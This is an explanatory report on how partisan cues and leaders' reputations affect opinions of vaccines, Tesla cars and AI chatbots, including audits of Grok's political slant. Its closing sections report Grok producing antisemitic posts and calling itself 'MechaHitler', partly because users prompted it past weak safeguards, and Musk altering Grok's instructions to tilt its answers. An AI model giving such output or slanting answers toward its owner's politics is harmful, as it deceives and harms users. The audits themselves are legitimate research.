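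Democrats supported geoengineering more than Republicans did, whichever party the messenger belonged to. The gap was about 1.7 points with a Republican messenger and about 2.5 points with a Democratic one, so most of the disagreement remained even though changing the messenger shifted it by 0.8 points. Support is different from a judgment of safety, since someone could think geoengineering is dangerous and still support it because they think a hotter planet is worse.

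### Vaccines before and after an election

In a 2020 experiment, Bokemper and colleagues (2021) described a future COVID-19 vaccine to Americans and varied when regulators approved it and which public figures endorsed it. People thought the vaccine was less safe and less effective, and were less willing to take it, if approval came a week before the presidential election rather than a week after. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, increased confidence among Democrats, Republicans and independents. It helped even when approval came before the election.

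The effect of timing can be reasonable, even though the date of an election can't change what a vaccine does to the body. Regulators under pressure to approve something by a certain date are more likely to approve a bad product, so their approval should reassure people less. The same is true of a safety report that an AI company publishes the day before a big launch. Fauci's endorsement presumably helped because people thought he would have objected to a rushed approval.

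During the pandemic, researchers worked with health authorities on a larger series of experiments, in which politicians were less effective than experts at encouraging vaccination. *Endorsements vs. information* reports that partisan endorsers often reduced people's intentions to get vaccinated, and that Trump's endorsement polarized those intentions. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often increased intentions and rarely divided the parties. As with Sanders and the stock plan, a politician's endorsement tended to lose a proposal more supporters than it gained.

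An endorsement can work better when it comes from the side people least expect. In October 2021, when Trump's supporters were among the Americans most reluctant to get vaccinated, researchers spent $100,000 showing YouTube users a 27-second video of him recommending the vaccine on Fox News. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) estimated that the ads led to 103 more vaccinations in the average treated county, or about 104,000 across 1,014 counties. That would be less than a dollar per vaccination. The estimate is uncertain, because an increase at least that large would have appeared by chance about one time in ten even if the ads did nothing.

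Unlike almost everything else here, this trial measured what people did rather than what they said. It can't show whether anyone changed their mind about the vaccine's safety, since some people may have already wanted it and needed encouragement. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a leader saying something that doesn't suit his side, such as Musk praising Claude's safety record.

### How AI differs from these cases

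AI is much more familiar than nanotechnology was in 2009. In Verasight's survey, 90% of adults had heard of ChatGPT, and 72% of those who knew of any AI tool had used one in the past month. Partisan cues should therefore be weaker for AI than for an unknown technology, because people have their own experience and because information about a policy tends to weaken the influence of party. But this should apply mainly to qualities that users can notice, such as how good the answers are. Using a chatbot every day doesn't teach people whether it would help a stranger build a weapon, so on that question partisan cues should be about as strong as they are for an unfamiliar technology.

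Findings appear to conflict on whether knowledge makes people less likely to follow leaders' cues. Barber and Pope found that people who knew little were especially likely to follow Trump. Yet *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* reports that once party leaders openly disagree, college-educated Democrats and Republicans differ more than less educated ones do. The results probably differ because everyone in an experiment learns what the leader thinks, while outside it only people who pay attention find out. If so, the least informed people would move the most in a survey experiment on AI, even if people who follow the news are the first to divide in real life.

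People can watch for a vaccine's side effects in themselves and their neighbors, but the AI dangers that worry them most are largely hard to observe. Verasight found that 51% of adults were very concerned about AI cyberattacks on hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure, 48% about biological or chemical weapons, and 46% about systems that humans can no longer control. Because people can't check such dangers themselves, partisan cues should influence judgments of AI more than judgments of a vaccine already in wide use. A serious accident that everyone could see would make those cues matter less to whether people judged the system dangerous, though the parties might still argue about whose fault it was.

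The parties' positions on AI are also less settled than their positions on vaccines had become by late 2021. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied state laws from 2019 to 2022 and surveyed 129 state legislators. They found that AI bills attracted support from both parties partly because there were no established partisan cues. Bipartisan support became less common as legislators tied AI to subjects the parties already fought over and began debating tougher rules. The paper also suggests that advocates associated with one party, including technology executives, can provoke opposition from the other.

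Voters still hadn't decided which party to trust on AI in September 2026. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll that gave Republicans a small edge, but a week later Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant edge for Democrats. Opinions about AI's economic effects are more settled. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians whose beliefs about who will gain and lose from AI already matched their politics fairly closely.

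Many Republicans don't seem to have a clear cue from President Trump on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% weren't sure. Seventy-three percent of Republicans prioritized safety over innovation in AI, but only 28% thought Trump did, and 42% thought he put innovation first. Either many Republicans disagree with what they believe is his position, or they haven't thought about it enough to notice the difference.

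Partisan cues should affect public opinion of AI less today than they would if both parties had settled positions, because many people haven't heard a clear one. But an experiment that tells people where their leader stands should have a larger effect now, since the information will be new to them. Experiments run now may therefore overstate how much party currently shapes opinions of AI, while giving some idea of how far the parties could move apart later.

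Barber and Pope's method would work well here because Trump's administration has both resisted and expanded government checks on AI, so researchers could truthfully present it as being on either side. They could ask people whether companies should have to disclose their safety tests, and then whether a model that passed those tests is safe. Almost nine in ten Republicans support disclosure when no politician is mentioned. If naming the administration changed only the first answer, partisanship would be affecting what people want the government to do but not how dangerous they think AI is.

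## What happened to Tesla sales after Elon Musk entered politics

Car sales are a much harder test of how far people will act on their opinion of a leader than survey reactions to a senator's name, because a new car costs tens of thousands of dollars. Tesla, the electric car company Musk runs, is the best-measured case of a chief executive's politics changing demand for a technical product. Most of the research was done by economists and marketing researchers, who measured purchases or intentions to buy, not judgments of safety.

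Between August 2021 and March 2025, the share of Democrats with a negative view of Musk rose from 28% to 92%, while the share of Republicans with a positive view rose from 30% to 75%, according to NBC polls cited in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025). This shift was bad for Tesla because Democrats had been buying its cars at about four times the rate of Republicans, according to Northeastern University's *Elon Musk’s embrace of Donald Trump is damaging Tesla, new research shows*.

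### Estimating the lost sales

Gillingham and colleagues used monthly registrations of new Teslas, other electric cars and hybrids in each US county, from March 2020 to April 2025. They didn't know who had bought each car, so they used the county's votes in the last two presidential elections to estimate buyers' politics. They dated the start of Musk's effect to October 2022, when he completed his purchase of Twitter.

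Comparing Tesla's total sales before and after Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 would mix his effect with that of everything else that went wrong, including a lack of new models and growing competition. The researchers instead compared the change in Democratic counties with the change in Republican ones, a method called difference-in-differences. Anything that affected both kinds of county equally cancels out. But the method works only if sales in both would have followed parallel trends without Musk, and sales had been growing faster in Democratic counties even before the purchase. Afterward this reversed, so something had clearly changed, but the researchers couldn't measure how much with this simple comparison.

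Their first solution was to assume that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line. The figures below show how fast the gap in monthly sales per 10,000 registered vehicles was changing between an entirely Democratic county and an entirely Republican one.

| | Tesla | Other electric cars and hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly change in the gap up to October 2022 | +0.147 | +0.171 |
| Monthly change in the gap afterwards | −0.048 | +0.361 |
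| Difference, attributed to Musk | −0.195 | +0.191 |

For any county and month, the estimated loss is then

$$\text{lost Teslas per 10,000 vehicles} = 0.195 \times m \times D$$

where m is the number of months since October 2022 and D is the Democratic share of the vote. Take a county with 500,000 vehicles that votes 60% Democratic. Two years after the Twitter purchase, it would be losing about 2.8 Tesla sales per 10,000 vehicles, or 140 cars a month. Across the country and the whole period, the losses add up to 1.02 million cars, equal to 67% of the Teslas actually sold. Other electric cars and hybrids gained almost exactly what Tesla lost, which raised their sales by 17%.

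The second solution tracked the difference between Tesla's sales and its rivals' sales in each county. This removes the effect of Democrats' growing interest in electric cars generally, and the trends before October 2022 were much closer to parallel. A buyer who switches from a Tesla to a rival changes the difference by two cars, so the researchers halved the result. They estimated that Tesla lost 1.26 million sales, equal to 83% of its actual sales, and that rivals' sales rose by 22%.

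This method still assumes that, without Musk, Democrats' preference for Teslas over rival cars would have changed in the same way as Republicans'. That assumption could easily be wrong. Established carmakers were bringing out more electric models, which presumably sold best where people already liked electric cars, so these models could have taken more sales from Tesla in Democratic counties whatever Musk did. Tesla may also have been running out of new customers in those counties, because the keenest buyers already owned its cars. Both methods would attribute these losses to Musk, so their similar totals aren't much reassurance.

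Both methods measure only the difference between how Democrats and Republicans reacted. To estimate lost sales from that difference, Gillingham and colleagues assumed that Musk's politics had no effect on Republican purchases. They checked this assumption against a YouGov poll from March 2025, in which 71% of Democratic voters said Musk was at least part of the reason they didn't own a Tesla or wouldn't consider one. Among Republican voters, 7% said the same, while 3% said he drew them towards the brand. Depending on how the researchers treated these answers, the true loss could be 8% higher or 5% lower than their estimate, so this assumption matters much less than the one about trends.

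### Could Tesla have sold a million more cars?

Industry analysts were skeptical. Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* noted that Tesla's best year in the United States was 2023, when it sold about 671,000 cars. Gillingham replied that Tesla had planned for higher sales than his team's estimates implied, and was expanding its factories and delivery network until sales stopped growing.

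His reply is a good answer to the objection that Tesla couldn't have built the cars, but it doesn't show that enough people would have bought them. The study implies that by the first quarter of 2025, monthly sales would have been about 150% higher without Musk's politics. Sales figures in *Tesla Is Reclaiming the U.S. EV Market as Legacy Automakers Retreat* (Otts, 2026) imply that Tesla sold about 48,000 cars a month in the first eight months of 2025. Adding 150% gives 120,000 a month, more than twice the record year's rate.

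The California estimate is even harder to believe. Gillingham and colleagues calculated that, without Musk's politics, Californians would have bought 139,700 more zero-emission vehicles in the first quarter of 2025. That is nearly as many cars as Tesla sold nationwide in an average quarter of the study period. They acknowledge having less data for California.

The direction of Musk's effect on Tesla sales is much more certain than its size. Interest in Tesla fell in Democratic counties soon after Musk bought Twitter, while interest in other electric cars and hybrids kept growing there. Even a third of the lower estimate would mean Tesla lost about 340,000 sales because of Musk.

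Tesla has since regained much of its market share without Musk leaving politics. Otts reported that its share of US electric car sales fell to a record low of 41% in 2025 but was 52% in the first eight months of 2026. Its sales were down 16% from the year before, but the whole market shrank by 30% as other carmakers retreated. Between July and September, Tesla sold 144,094 cars in the US, 15% more than in the previous quarter, according to 金融界's *特斯拉2026年第三季度美国电动汽车销量达14.4万辆，超越其他品牌总和* (2026). Musk was spending heavily on Republican campaigns at the time.

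The recovery doesn't show that Democrats forgave Musk, because rising fuel prices made electric cars more attractive and buyers had fewer alternatives from other companies. Finding out whether Democrats came back would require repeating the county comparison with 2026 data.

### Musk's endorsement in Germany

In December 2024, Musk endorsed Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right German party. *Political Identity and Consumer Behaviour* (Buggle, Butschek and Tenschert, 2026) compared monthly Tesla registrations across Germany's 400 districts before and after the endorsement. Before it, sales had followed parallel trends in districts with different politics. Afterwards, sales rose by about 18% relative to less AfD-leaning districts for each additional standard deviation of AfD support. In the quarter of districts where the AfD was strongest, the rise was about 30%, or roughly two extra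 cars per district per month. The paper found no such effect when it repeated the analysis as if the endorsement had come one or two years earlier.

These increases are relative, so Tesla could have lost customers everywhere. If sales fell by 60% in left-leaning districts and by 48% in right-leaning ones, that would be a 30% relative increase in the right-leaning ones. Buggle and colleagues think the endorsement attracted some right-leaning buyers, but the comparison between districts could give the same result if sales had only fallen less in right-leaning districts.

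Overall sales did fall. The researchers estimated what Tesla would have sold by combining the sales of other electric brands whose past sales had moved similarly. By this estimate, Tesla sold about 13,000 fewer cars than expected in the first half of 2025, a shortfall of 63%. If everyone who rejected a Tesla bought another electric car instead, the comparison brands would have gained as many sales as Tesla lost, making the estimate twice the true loss. The researchers' lower bound is therefore 6,500 cars, worth at least €241 million.

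The national estimate is weaker evidence than the comparison between districts that Musk's politics hurt sales. If buyers were waiting for a new model, for example, total sales would fall, but they would have no obvious reason to fall more in Green districts than in AfD ones.

### Why the two countries differ

Tesla's losses in the United States and Germany were similar in proportion to sales. If American sales in early 2025 would have been 150% higher without Musk's politics, they were 60% below that level. The German shortfall was 63%, or about 46% using the lower bound.

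The studies seem to disagree about where Tesla's lost customers went, possibly because they counted different cars. The American study, which included ordinary hybrids, found that buyers apparently replaced almost every lost Tesla sale with another electric car or a hybrid. Buggle and colleagues, who didn't include ordinary hybrids, found no sign that left-leaning German districts bought more of other electric brands. Gillingham and colleagues also found no measurable switching in California when they looked only at plug-in cars. Former Tesla customers in both countries may have bought hybrids. Some Germans may also have put off buying a car, since the data cover only seven months after the endorsement.

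The apparent gains on the German right are also less surprising because Tesla had sold relatively few cars in AfD areas before 2024, so a few extra buyers would make a large percentage difference. The American researchers assumed there was no gain among Republicans, partly because Tesla sales in heavily Republican counties followed much the same trend as before.

Germany is the better case for isolating the effect of Musk's reputation. His endorsement of the AfD was sudden, and Google searches connecting him with the party rose sharply at the time. Searches connecting him with the right had not risen comparably when he endorsed Trump in July 2024. He also had no role in the German government, so very few Germans had a personal grievance against him on top of a political disagreement, unlike Americans who lost federal jobs to his cost-cutting.

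### What buyers say they want

Surveys can show what individuals think, which county and district totals can't. In *Liberals are less willing to buy Teslas than other electric vehicles*, Flores, Burgess and colleagues (2025) ran four split-ballot experiments between November 2023 and March 2025, each with roughly 500 to 700 Americans. They asked some people how likely they were to choose an "electric vehicle" as their next car, and asked others the same question about a "Tesla".

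*Elon Musk’s political persona linked to waning interest in Teslas among liberals* (Petrova, 2025) reports that liberals were generally positive about buying an electric vehicle but negative about buying a Tesla. Conservatives didn't want either. Among liberals, those with a lower opinion of Musk showed a bigger drop in interest when asked about a Tesla rather than electric vehicles in general, and this link grew stronger over time.

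Random assignment shows that the word "Tesla" lowered liberals' interest, but the name, like "Grok", suggests more than Musk. The researchers couldn't randomly assign opinions of Musk, and some people may have come to dislike him because of a bad experience with a Tesla. The link between opinions of him and interest in Teslas grew during months when his politics became more visible, which is better evidence of his influence. Liberals' interest in electric vehicles of any make also fell somewhat. Amanda Carrico, one of the researchers, suggested in CU Boulder's *Liberals hit the brakes on buying Teslas* that some of them had wanted a Tesla and didn't think the alternatives were as good.

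Another study, by Kyle Endres, Donald Green and Costas Panagopoulos, found that Republicans did warm to Tesla. It used YouGov's regular brand surveys from January 2023 to March 2025. After Musk endorsed Trump, the share of Republicans who would consider buying a Tesla rose from 7.0% to 10.2%, while the share of Democrats barely changed, from 9.1% to 8.9%. Opinions of Tesla's reputation changed much more, falling about 10 points among Democrats and rising about eight among Republicans.

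The change among Democrats was small despite a million lost sales, probably in part because many had already rejected Tesla before the endorsement. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk is winning Republican fans. Can Tesla win them over, too?* (2025) reported that the share of car shoppers who would "definitely consider" a Tesla fell by nearly two-thirds between October 2021 and December 2024. It also reported that the average Tesla buyer in 2024 was, for the first time, more likely to be a Republican than a Democrat, but only because Democrats were leaving.

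Tesla's reputation among Republicans improved more than their interest in buying its cars. A Republican can express support for Musk in a survey without wanting an electric car. Similarly, the solar geoengineering experiment changed trust in the messenger more than support for the technology.

### Musk against range and charging speed

In *When the CEO Becomes the Brand*, Ofek and Orme (2026) studied how much a better car would make up for an unpopular leader, which none of these surveys shows. They ran a large experiment on American car shoppers using choice-based conjoint analysis, in which people repeatedly choose between products that differ in several features at once. The choices show how much of one feature people will give up for another. For example, a shopper might prefer a Ford to an otherwise identical Tesla, but switch to the Tesla if it could go 60 miles further on a charge.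 For that shopper, Tesla's brand is a disadvantage worth about 60 miles of range.

Tesla's overall appeal had declined, as had the amount people would pay for its cars. Right-leaning shoppers liked the brand more than before, while left-leaning shoppers liked it less. Ofek and Orme concluded that Tesla could win back customers more effectively by improving driving range and charging speed than by competing on politics, because a political message that attracts one side tends to repel the other.

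If the experiment's findings are right, many people who dislike Musk's politics still respond to the quality of his product. The experiment is designed much like the ideal study of AI safety, with range and charging speed in place of a safety record. But conjoint experiments ask people to take each product's features as given. Drivers can soon check a car's advertised range, while chatbot users can't easily check a safety record, so a clean record might help xAI less than a longer range helps Tesla.

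### Conviction or display

People may avoid Teslas on principle or because they don't want their neighbors to see them in one. Musk's supporters can likewise buy Teslas out of principle or to show others where they stand. The Free Press described a former Republican congressional candidate who bought a Model Y to support Musk and posted a video of herself in it, but still hadn't driven it days later.

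The difference matters for AI because chatbot use is usually less visible to others than car ownership. If people reject a leader's products mainly to send a message to others, his politics should have much less effect on which chatbot they use than on which car they buy.

Hou and Poliquin (2024) tested this in *Political Consumerism* by starting a real coffee company. They recruited 1,198 people in pairs who knew each other, mostly spouses or romantic partners. Everyone chose between a bag of coffee and a cash bonus of 25 cents to $4, with a one-in-12 chance of receiving what they chose. Half read only about the coffee, while the others also read a statement supporting gun rights by the company's chief executive. The researchers told some pairs that each person would see the other's choice, and kept the other pairs' choices private.

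Among the 900 people who wanted stricter gun laws, the statement made them 18 percentage points less likely to choose the coffee when the choice was private and six points less likely when it was public. If they were mainly trying to impress their partners, the effect should have been larger in public. The difference between private and public choices wasn't statistically significant across the whole experiment, so the safest conclusion is that people will reject a product over its leader's politics even in private. Hou and Poliquin estimated that the company would have to cut its price by 75% to offset the statement's effect on this group. People who wanted looser laws seemed to like the coffee more after reading the statement, but there were only 68 of them, too few to be sure.

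Hou told UVA Darden, his business school, that a chief executive's views would matter "just as much for things like motor oil". This probably goes too far, because the audience for participants' choices in the experiment was so small and friendly. Of those who wanted stricter gun laws, 83% said their partner felt much the same way. A person whose spouse already knows their views on guns gains little by turning down a bag of coffee, but strangers can infer something about a person from the Tesla in their driveway. The experiment shows that conviction alone can change what people buy, though it doesn't rule out that display also matters for cars.

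It also can't show how long the reaction lasts. An earlier study, *The effects of CEO activism* (Hou and Poliquin, 2023), used phone location data to track visits to stores whose chief executives had called for gun control after mass shootings, and found that visits fell by 3%. UCLA Anderson Review reported that the drop was larger in Republican counties and lasted about four weeks.

Tesla kept losing sales for at least two and a half years. Musk kept giving people new reasons to be angry, and he is much better known than Amodei or Altman. A single political statement by either of them may resemble a retailer's statement on guns more than Musk's years in politics.

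### Refusing to buy is not the same as feeling unsafe

Someone who believes Teslas protect their drivers better than any other car may still refuse to buy one because they don't want to give Musk money. Someone else may buy one to support him despite thinking its driver-assistance software is dangerous. In both cases, the effect on sales is the opposite of what we would expect from the person's view of the car's safety.

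The coffee experiment gives some evidence that people judge a product's quality separately from its chief executive's politics. In a follow-up survey, people who had seen the gun-rights statement gave more weight to the chief executive's values than those who hadn't, but no more weight to the coffee's likely quality. Hou and Poliquin inferred that people weren't using his politics to guess how good the coffee was. This is only indirect evidence against a halo effect, because the survey asked how much quality had mattered to the choice, not how good people expected the coffee to be. The result also may not apply to cars, because bad coffee does much less harm than a car crash.

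Some Tesla owners seem to make the same distinction. Fortune (2023) reported on a Bloomberg survey in which most Model 3 owners thought Musk's public statements were harming the company's mission, yet they increasingly distinguished between him and the car. But owners have driven the car, and people who have never been in one have less to weigh against their opinion of Musk.

Buggle and colleagues counted private advertisements for used Teslas on a large German website and found no lasting increase in left-leaning districts compared with right-leaning ones after Musk endorsed the AfD. People who decide that their car is dangerous have a strong reason to get rid of it, while those who only dislike its maker can keep driving it. The average district had only one advertisement every two months, so the study could have missed a modest rise, but a widespread fear among left-leaning owners that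 their Teslas had become unsafe should still have been visible.

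## Whether AI systems behave as their leaders' reputations suggest

Many people think a leader's politics affect how a chatbot behaves, whereas they can refuse to buy a Tesla because of Musk without believing anything about the car. Vice President JD Vance has argued that the people building AI will push their politics into its answers. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, objected that Vance had overlooked Musk, the one builder who had been caught doing it.

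Researchers can test whether chatbots behave as their leaders' reputations suggest by auditing what the chatbots write. Grok is the main test case because its owner's politics are well known. Nearly all the audits measure political slant, which is only one of the things people mean by "safe".

### Audits of Grok that seem to disagree

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a 2025 test in which researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes. They compared the answers with results from 2024, when Grok had scored left of center like most of its rivals, according to The Decoder. Grok was the only mainstream chatbot whose answers had clearly shifted in line with political change in Washington. It moved right on the 62-question Political Compass Test, but Pew's 16-question quiz still classified it as an "establishment liberal".

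*Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding* (Dolan, 2025) describes a test in which Manny Rayner of the University of South Australia found little difference between Grok and other models. Rayner asked five models to assess ten statements, arranged in five opposing pairs. In one pair, the first statement said the Earth was 6,000 years old and the second said it was about 4.5 billion. All five models reached the same conclusion on nine of the ten statements. Grok argued that human emissions are warming the planet and that Donald Trump is a "chronic liar". The test is small, since a model that accepts one statement in a pair more or less has to reject the other.

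Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, found much bigger differences. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, they had six models write about 107 policy proposals in 77 formats, such as essays, speeches and social media posts. Another AI model rated each text from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to +2 (entirely in favor). When the prompts didn't ask for a particular side, Grok's scores had an average correlation of 0.627 with those of the other five models. The other models' averages ranged from 0.773 to 0.823.

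Grok differed most from the other models on migration, crime and gender. It scored +1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged −0.03. Part of the difference may come from a tendency to argue for whatever the user brings up. Grok wrote mostly one-sided supportive texts on 50 of the 107 proposals, more than any other model, and many of the migration and crime proposals were conservative. But that tendency can't explain its answers on gender, because Grok opposed a third legal gender (−0.46), which the other models favored (+0.83). It was also more supportive than they were of repealing Sweden's gender recognition law (+1.92 against +0.79).

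Grok was the outlier by correlation, which compares how the models rank the proposals. GPT, which usually wrote balanced texts, was the outlier by average distance between scores. Grok was also not clearly aligned with the Swedish right, since it was about equally close to the center-left Social Democrats and the conservative Moderates.

### Questions, prompts and versions

These results conflict less than they seem to. Brookings measured political movement, and a chatbot that starts on the left can move far to the right and still be liberal. Rayner mostly asked about facts, on which a liberal chatbot and a conservative one should agree if both are accurate. Most of the Swedish proposals were about values, so they had no correct answer for the models to converge on.

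A Washington Post test of Grok 4.3, the version used in the Swedish study, supports this reading. Schaul reported it in June 2026 in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, Grok gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers, only right-leaning ones in 33%, and both in 27%. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 80%, 3% and 17%. Grok was the most right-leaning of the six models but still leaned slightly left. GPT-5.5's 3% was a single answer, which implies about 30 questions, so Grok's leftward lean amounts to about two answers.

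On trans rights, Grok argued only the conservative side. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* noted that this matches Musk's public position exactly, and took it as a sign of deliberate intervention. Such intervention would fit the Swedish results on gender. But many conservatives share Musk's view, so the match alone doesn't show that he influenced Grok's response.

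How researchers ask can completely change the result. In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two newer models whom to vote for in 479 American races and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 picked Republicans 92% of the time, while GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats 97% of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026).

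Those percentages leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the full counts. Convovo asked each model about each race three times, which produced 1,437 answers per model. Grok refused 375 times and named a Republican 952 times, or 66% of all its answers. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Because the second test changed two things at once, the lack of search may not be the only reason refusals increased.

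The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the original question. Convovo had reached the models through an API, the connection that software developers use. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that testing through the API doesn't reflect what ChatGPT users experience. Parikh replied that simple prompts also got the apps to make recommendations, which largely matched the earlier ones. A typical voter who asks Grok once will probably get a refusal, but someone using another company's product built on the same model might not.

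Apps and APIs can also differ because companies give their apps extra instructions. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces xAI's instructions for Grok 4, which allow Grok to ignore a user's demand for a certain format or a partisan answer to a subjective political question. Political quizzes make this sort of demand because they require one of a few fixed answers. Brookings used the paid app, so its results might have been different through the API.

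Grok also changed a good deal between audits. Rayner tested Grok 4 in 2025, and Convovo tested Grok 4.7 a year later. Nobody asked the earlier versions whom to vote for, so the audits can't show whether Grok shifted toward Republicans in between.

### What readers think when they don't know the maker

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) put 30 political questions to 24 models and collected 180,126 judgments of the answers from 10,007 Americans. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived left-leaning slant, about four times that of Google's. Both Democrats and Republicans ranked xAI's models second for perceived slant.

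Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the researchers anonymized the answers, so opinions of Musk can't have affected the ratings unless raters recognized Grok's style. In the later round that put Grok furthest to the left, Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in every major model, according to Free Systems. Leader reputation can't explain that gap, because the raters didn't know whose models they were rating. If a survey names Grok and finds a party gap in perceived slant, part of that gap would probably have existed without Musk.

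Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, also hid the models' names. In their study, PARETO, 7,434 Americans read answers to questions about 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. Each person rated each answer on seven similar statements, so the study's 208,152 ratings come from 29,736 readings. The table shows how far people on each side of an issue approved of the models' ordinary answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column uses unrounded scores.

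| Model | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Liberal lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Llama (Meta) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Gemini (Google) | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Grok (xAI) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

Grok looks balanced here only because liberals liked it less than they liked the other models. Conservatives preferred Claude's answers to Grok's. The difference is small, but it probably isn't chance, because each model's ordinary answers were read about 3,700 times. A conservative who chooses Grok because of Musk might therefore be slightly happier with Claude's answers, even though Trump's allies have attacked Anthropic's leader.

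Grok's average also combines large, opposing slants on different topics. Liberals preferred its answers on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, while conservatives preferred them on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. Users who care about only one of these subjects wouldn't find Grok balanced.

Instructions made a bigger difference than the choice of company. When Stray and colleagues told GPT to write one paragraph for each side, its liberal lead fell from 0.12 to 0.01 and approval among conservatives rose from 0.60 to 0.68. When they told it to argue the liberal side, conservative approval fell to 0.47, although OpenAI had the same chief executive throughout.

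Anthropic has also tested how models handle matching requests from opposite political sides. eWeek's *Anthropic* reports that Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, Anthropic's own Claude models scored 94% and 95%, and GPT-5 scored 89%. The test is more credible because Anthropic published a result in which a rival did better. But AI models did the grading, and Free Systems found that such grades often differ from what Americans perceive. The Swedish study has the same weakness, since its planned check by human coders was incomplete when the paper appeared.

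### Grokipedia and the candidates Musk backed

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. If Musk wanted to use it for political ends, he might start with the biographies of candidates he was spending money on. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) looked for this in the biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians. It used an AI classifier to estimate whether the writer of each sentence seemed to support conservatives or liberals, and compared the results for Grokipedia and Wikipedia.

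In February 2026, 89% of the Republican biographies sounded more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Among Democrats, 53% did, and the average Democratic biography hardly moved. In races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000, the 27 Republican biographies had shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without its money. The difference of 0.016 could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.039 to 0.072). The study therefore found no sign of favoritism towards the politicians Musk supported, but with so few candidates it could have missed an extra rightward shift of up to half the size of the other Republicans' shift.

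A lack of favors for particular candidates doesn't make the encyclopedia neutral. Koch and Posztos also compared each biography's shift with the politician's voting record in Congress and found that

$$\text{shift to the right} = 0.067 + 0.227 \times \text{ideology}$$

where ideology is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. They concluded that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favoring a party. But the stretch is far from even. By this formula, a Republican at +0.4 moves right by about 0.16, while a Democrat at −0.4 moves left by only 0.02.

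It is harder to say whether this helps Republicans, because the classifier can't distinguish a biography that takes a politician's side from one that describes their positions in more detail. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) found that Grokipedia was biased in favor of most of the members of government in the study, especially those on the economic right, and less favorable to those with socially liberal views. This pattern matches Musk's general outlook more closely than his campaign spending.

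### How well a leader's politics predicts slant

Grok was to the right of its rivals, as Musk's politics would suggest, in the Washington Post test, the Swedish study, PARETO and the Convovo test, all from 2026, but not in either round of blind ratings in 2025. The stronger guess that Grok is a conservative chatbot was wrong much more often, with the Convovo test as the main exception.

Leaders' reputations are even less reliable guides to other companies' models. PARETO and the Washington Post both found ChatGPT to be to the left of Claude, although Altman has donated to Trump's inaugural fund and Amodei has clashed with the administration. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg apologized publicly for "too much censorship" as his company moved closer to the administration, but Llama's answers still appealed more to liberals.

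The most likely reason is that companies train their chatbots on much the same text. Brookings points to Reddit, whose users lean left, as a major source. This training data pulls the models in the same direction whoever is in charge, so a leader's politics will make a visible difference only if the company acts to counteract that pull, as Musk's did.

### Musk's changes to Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". According to Brookings, Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day he released a new version, which answered "sub-replacement fertility rates".

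xAI also changed the chatbot's general instructions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune on July 8 that Grok now had to assume that some information from the media was biased. It had recently told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. That month Grok also produced antisemitic posts and embraced the name "MechaHitler".

Musk announced that he would change one of Grok's answers, and the answer changed. This is much better evidence of a leader's influence than any quiz score, but it doesn't show how far that influence extended. Brookings cites a New York Times comparison in which Grok's answers moved right on more than half of a set of political questions between May and July. But the blind raters who put Grok furthest left were judging models available by late that summer. The changes may have affected only some subjects,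 or the app but not the API.

The cause of the antisemitic posts is also disputed. Free Systems blamed Musk's hasty changes. The Decoder attributed Grok's racist and antisemitic output to xAI's deliberate neglect of safety guidelines and to X users who prompted it. Both explanations could be true, since a system with weak safeguards is easier to prompt into such output. The Grok 4 instructions in *Don't Change My View* include one to reject any inappropriate posts of its own that it finds online, so xAI apparently worried that old outputs were influencing new ones.

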